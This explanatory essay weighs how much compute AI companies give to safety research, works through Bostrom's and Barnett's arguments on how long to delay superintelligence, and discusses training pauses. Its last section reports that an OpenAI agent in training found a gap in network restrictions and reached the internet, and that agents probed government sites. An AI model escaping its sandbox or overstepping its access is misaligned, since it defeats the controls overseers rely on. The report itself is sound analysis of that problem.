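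One person told Fortune that OpenAI had never settled whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. If the New Yorker's percentage refers to the same stock of compute, the team got less than half of what it was due even if the promise meant 5% a year. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so the promised amount would be a shrinking share of the company's total as it acquired more. If the total doubled every year, the mid-2023 stock would be a sixteenth of it after four years, and 20% of that stock would be 1.25% of the total.

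Companies have since disclosed more, though their figures measure different things. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that frontier companies report how they divide their compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate excludes compute used to serve customers, so safety's share of Anthropic's total compute would be lower. Anthropic cautioned that the share is a poor measure of overall effort because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

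*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had paused some of its frontier training, said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use. OpenAI had promised a similar percentage of compute in 2023 for research into controlling models, but the new figure covers monitoring what models do.

Outsiders could in principle check such figures. Anthropic, quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The company plans to have independent evaluators monitor its measurements. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job and publish the totals. Their example compares a company that uses 66% of its compute for capabilities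 research with one that has cut this to 20%. They estimate that strong auditing could limit errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, an auditor could easily detect a cut from 66% to 20%, but might be unable to tell whether a company had really doubled its safety share from 5% to 10%.

### How large a share, and of what

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach a set score on an index of AI capability, and more after that. ptd bases the figure on nuclear power, where safety often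 accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. That range reflects what one industry spends to meet its own safety standards, so it doesn't measure how much additional safety compute would reduce risk at an AI company. ptd defends the 25% figure mainly as a politically achievable first step.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones considered society's budget as a whole in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He started with the value American policymakers commonly place on preventing one death, roughly $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. He also noted that the country gave up about 4% of its output in 2020 to fight Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of around 0.3%. His model allows for different levels of risk and different beliefs about how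 much spending can reduce it. In most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1% of national output a year was justified, even if future generations counted for nothing.

The assumption about how well the spending works is the weakest of these, because nobody has measured its effect. A program that removed only a hundredth of a 1% risk would be worth $1,000 per person, compared with $100,000 for eliminating the risk. Charles Jones's estimate is strong evidence that society should spend far more if useful safety projects are available, but it doesn't identify those projects.

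A percentage target has the same limitation, because the best split depends on the value of the last chip in each use, as with the gardener's hours. A company could equalize those values with a safety share of 6% or 40%, depending on how quickly the returns fall. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is harmful will put a negative value on the last capabilities chip, and will want to move chips to safety even if safety research can barely use them.

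Extra chips help safety research only if its researchers don't already have enough. Suppose each experiment takes one researcher and 100 chips for a month. A team of 20 researchers with 1,000 chips can run ten experiments. A 21st researcher would add nothing, while another 100 chips would allow an eleventh experiment. If the same team had 4,000 chips, doubling that number would raise the share of compute the company reports for safety without producing more research. The rejected GPU requests suggest that the Superalignment team was short of chips. Anthropic's 6% could mean that its safety teams are also short of chips, or that they have all they can use.

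AI systems are also starting to do the researchers' work. 凤凰网 reported that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As this continues, a safety team with too few people can use compute to make up part of the shortfall, which strengthens the case for giving it more. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge results, so human judgment could become the next bottleneck.

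Safety work can be hard to separate from capabilities work. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but the same system could just as well be used to make the next model more capable. An older example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. 80,000 Hours notes that it made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field by making them more useful. If a safety project removes three units of risk but adds two by hastening more dangerous systems, its net benefit is one unit. A project that removes only two units but has no such side effect would be a better use of the same chips, though both count equally toward a 25% target.

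### Who should give up the chips

Extra compute for safety has to come from capabilities research or from serving customers. Gan, an economist, modeled this choice for a single company during the 18 months in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Gan measures the cost of each policy by the services customers lose.

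Moving chips from customers to safety research reduces the services customers get now but doesn't change the pace of progress. Moving chips from capabilities research slows progress, which gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. But it also keeps the world at each dangerous level for longer, and customers have to wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research will eventually free up. If customers could use all those chips as soon as they were freed, their share would jump from 45% to 95%. Delay would then deprive them of a lot, so customers would be the better source of chips for safety. If they could use none of the freed chips, capabilities research would be the better source. The better source changes when customers' later share is about 64%.

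It also depends on how much compute capabilities research already has, because the more it has, the less a cut of a given size slows it down. Gan calculates that once capabilities research takes more than about 64% of compute, it becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip it frees. In 2026, at least 73% of one frontier company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which Gan interprets as putting the company above that threshold.

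In the main scenario, customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would have received over the period, and the company spends more of the freed compute on safety early on, when what it learns can protect against more of the later danger. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The starting risks and the rate at which safety research reduces them are assumptions. The comparison between customers and capabilities research is more informative because it shows what each would have to give up.

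### The price of falling behind

Companies that say they take the risks seriously defend their capabilities research by arguing that if they fall behind, they will lose their influence over how safely everyone else builds AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, made this case in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He argued that a company at the frontier can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, try out policies that governments might later require, and report what the most advanced models can do. There is some evidence that rivals do copy. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its safeguards to its models' abilities, and 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind over the following year.

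Karnofsky also denied that AI companies are trapped in a race that they all wish would slow down. He thought too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't care, and would welcome Anthropic's departure. He expected that if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly, which he would like, but the overall result would be worse. Wiblin disclosed that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company.

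One reply is that any company can use this argument to put off spending on safety indefinitely. The argument's strength depends on how far behind a particular transfer of compute would leave the company, which can be roughly estimated from Gan's equations. Moving five percentage points of compute from capabilities research would double the safety share from 5% to 10% and delay the end of the 18-month period by about 18 days, assuming that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it receives. If the pace rose in direct proportion to compute, the delay would be about 24 days. A company in a very close race might lose its lead, but one two months ahead would keep most of it. Cutting capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, as in the example from Dean and Larsen, would add about seven months under the square-root assumption. A company that did this alone could well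 lose its place at the frontier, so the fear of falling behind is a much better argument against large cuts by one company than against doubling a small safety share.

The other reply is that influence is worth the resources spent on it only if the company will use it when doing so is expensive. The strictest critics think commercial pressure already outweighs safety, and point to the safety-minded people who left OpenAI. Karnofsky answers that many safety measures place little burden on a company, so it can adopt them without falling behind and its rivals have little reason to refuse. This is plausible for filters that block dangerous requests, but less so for halting a profitable model or dropping out of the race, which Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day have to do. He is wary of arguments for the company that depend on it making such large sacrifices.

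## Delaying superintelligence

If one AI company slows down, a rival may take its place at the frontier. The opportunity cost of a worldwide delay in reaching superintelligence is that everyone who would have benefited has to wait, and some of them die first. Two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published 23 years apart, imply losses from a year's delay that differ by a factor of about twenty million. Most of the difference comes from whether the losses include those of people who do not yet exist.

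### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that stars are radiating energy into empty space that an advanced civilization could use to support life. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could sustain ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

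Bostrom concluded that for a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the probability that humanity gets to enjoy it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. On this impersonal view, which counts possible future people too, a year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

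Bostrom's figure leaves out other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that threaten humanity during the delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. If they had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, another year of waiting would have to cut the AI risk by roughly 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, a million times Bostrom's figure. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent.

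Toby Ord has questioned the value of speeding up progress. If faster progress also brings forward the end of humanity, for instance because a new technology causes it, people reach each stage sooner but get no extra time at the best one. Faster progress has the astronomical value Bostrom calculated only if it doesn't change when humanity ends.

Bostrom's 2003 paper also considered the person-affecting view, that what matters is how choices affect people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. But those people might also live to enjoy the new technology if it came soon enough. Bostrom wrote that someone with this view should give speed more weight and balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. He worked out that balance in 2026.

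### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse aging. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

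Suppose launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise raises average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching now gives people more years on average than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If success raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom warns against concluding that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation behind that figure compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, but people could also launch it later, when it is safer, so never launching may not be the best alternative to launching now.

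### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. The wait that gives people alive today the most years on average is then

*t\** = (1/*r*) ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) ÷ (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

Here *t\** is the wait in years, and *p₀* is the probability that launching today would kill everyone. The yearly death rate is *m₀* before a launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m₁* after a successful one (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). The speed of safety progress is *r*. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

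If the risk is 20%, launching now gives people an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years of life. Anyone who waits a year has a 2.5% chance of dying first, which lowers the average by 28 years. They also live through the year of waiting, so the net loss is 27 years. Each percentage point of risk removed adds 14 years, so the wait breaks even if it removes about 1.9 points.

For any risk *p*, the break-even condition is

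*r* × *p* = *m₀*(1 − *p*) − *m₁*

The left side is how much risk a year of research removes, and the right side is how much it has to remove to justify the delay. Setting the derivative of life expectancy with respect to the launch date to zero gives the same equation. Solving it for *p* shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *r*), and *t\** is how long the risk takes to fall that far. The table shows the results for an initial risk of 50%.

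| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait | Best wait with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | None | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

It makes sense to wait longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the first year of research removes half a percentage point, less than the 1.2 points or so needed for the wait to break even. If it falls by 50% a year, research makes a launch fairly safe so quickly that there is no reason to wait long.

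The last column discounts later years of life at 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 years of life expectancy count as about 33, and 40 years as about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. With slow safety progress, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

When safety progress is slow, the best wait changes again in other tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people also value each extra year less the more years they already have, the best wait is 4.4 years. These adjustments all concern the value of years of life, not AI. When safety progress is fast, the best wait stays between three and four years despite them.

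### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or less a year after that. If such a system is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it as soon as possible and then pause for about 1.3 years before deploying it. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

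The strategy works only if the developer can pause at the end. A developer with a long lead could use some of it for safety tests, but Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months, much less than 1.3 years. A developer who speeds up the first stage and then cannot pause saves time but loses the most productive period for safety research.

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A pause could come too early to help, or push research into military programs and less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended. A pause could also become a permanent ban, which would give up the benefits of superintelligence.

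### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues for accelerating AI because of its potential benefits to people alive today, such as faster medical progress and much greater prosperity. He would accept a one-year delay that reduced the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that reduced it by one. The smallest reduction he would accept for each year of delay is therefore between 0.1 and 10 points, a range that includes Bostrom's 1.9.

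Barnett also thinks that the risk of extinction is very low, which in Bostrom's simplest model is almost enough to rule out delay. If the risk is below about 2.4%, the deaths during a one-year delay would outweigh the benefit even if research that year removed all of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 20% can agree that just as many people would die during the delay and still favor waiting.

Barnett's estimate of the deaths from delay is too high. He says that a ten-year delay would mean nearly a billion deaths that AI might have prevented, but at 170,000 deaths a day, only about 620 million people would die of any cause in that time.

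Barnett also replies to Bostrom's 2003 argument. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the universe empty, but AI systems that killed everyone would still exist and might settle the galaxies themselves. Barnett would therefore consider human extinction caused by AI a disaster for the eight billion people killed, but not the loss of 10²³ future lives. This reply depends on whether the AI systems would have any experience at all, and whether their lives would be worth living. Barnett thinks it is a mistake to assume that only biological minds matter.

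More generally, he doubts that anyone can predict what a delay would do over billions of years, and says nobody would accept such a forecast in a debate about housing. This is a good objection to most claims about the distant future, but it is weaker against claims about extinction, because if humanity dies out, no humans will be alive a million years later.

Barnett expects delay to add little safety because planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer through widespread use, which revealed problems that engineers could fix. But even the worst accidents with these technologies left enough people alive to learn from them. Learning from use also takes time, and faster progress shortens the time between one system's failures and the next system's release.

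### What the calculation leaves out

Many commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people care about more than their own years of life. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, and that people also want their parents to live longer, which favors developing superintelligence sooner.

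Commenters disagreed about how much ordinary people care about humanity's distant future. Some cited falling birth rates and a survey in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad, while others cited nuclear waste rules that cover centuries into the future. But even modest concern makes the delay much longer under Bostrom's formula. One reader reran it for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. This would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, and people would still have an average of about 1,000 years left to live.

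Superintelligence may not be the only way to extend life. The opportunity cost of delaying it includes only the years of life that people could not gain another way, just as a surgeon's counterfactual impact excludes patients whom someone else would have saved. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-aging medicine could justify a much longer wait. He models what would happen if death rates fell sharply without superintelligence, but does not estimate how likely that is. Readers also suggested cryonics, which preserves people at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom thought there was a reasonable chance that current methods preserve people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone signs up.

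His simple model also treats death as the worst possible result, but one commenter feared that a few powerful people would control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If half of all failed launches led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, instead of death, the highest risk at which launching beats never launching would fall from 97% to about 65%. This limit would fall much further if only the rich received the new treatments, because most people would take the same risk for little or no gain.

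The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to analyze the interests of existing people first and leaving future generations for later. Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one view implies, but Häggström worries that policymakers will treat the results as advice. He also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

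This objection would apply even if all of Bostrom's numbers were right, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are. But delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A majority of younger and healthier people could outvote them.

Another dispute is whether slowing progress harms people or only fails to benefit them. Barnett says a government that blocks medical progress harms patients, much as a gunman would by stopping a surgeon from operating. His critics answer that regulators who slow research are only failing to provide a benefit, and that calling this a harm makes rapid progress the default. The choice of default does not change how many years of life people can expect from launching now or later, but it matters to people who think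 causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. They would give deaths from a failed launch more weight than deaths from disease during a delay, and would accept a longer wait.

### An eleven-day pause

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company says the pause ended on October 1.

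If a pause delayed superintelligence by 11 days, about 1.9 million people would die in that time. On Bostrom's person-affecting model with a 20% risk, the pause would need to reduce the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to be worthwhile. On his 2003 figures, a reduction of three billionths of a percentage point would be enough.

But superintelligence arrives when the first developer builds it, so a pause at a company that is behind may delay nothing. If OpenAI were five days ahead of its nearest rival, pausing for 11 days would delay arrival by at most five. The delay could be even shorter if its researchers spent the pause on work they would need to do later anyway. The pause could still reduce risk by giving OpenAI time to close the gap, and if it didn't delay arrival, patients would lose nothing. However, OpenAI could fall behind its rivals.

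A pause is more likely to delay superintelligence if several leading companies take part. In August, OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios suggested in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that this might put the two companies on different release schedules. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

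Governments may worry more about losing their lead in AI than about the years of life lost to delay. President Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). If the United States slowed down alone, China might catch up, and new medical treatments might be delayed only slightly. A joint slowdown could preserve the US lead, but patients everywhere would wait longer.
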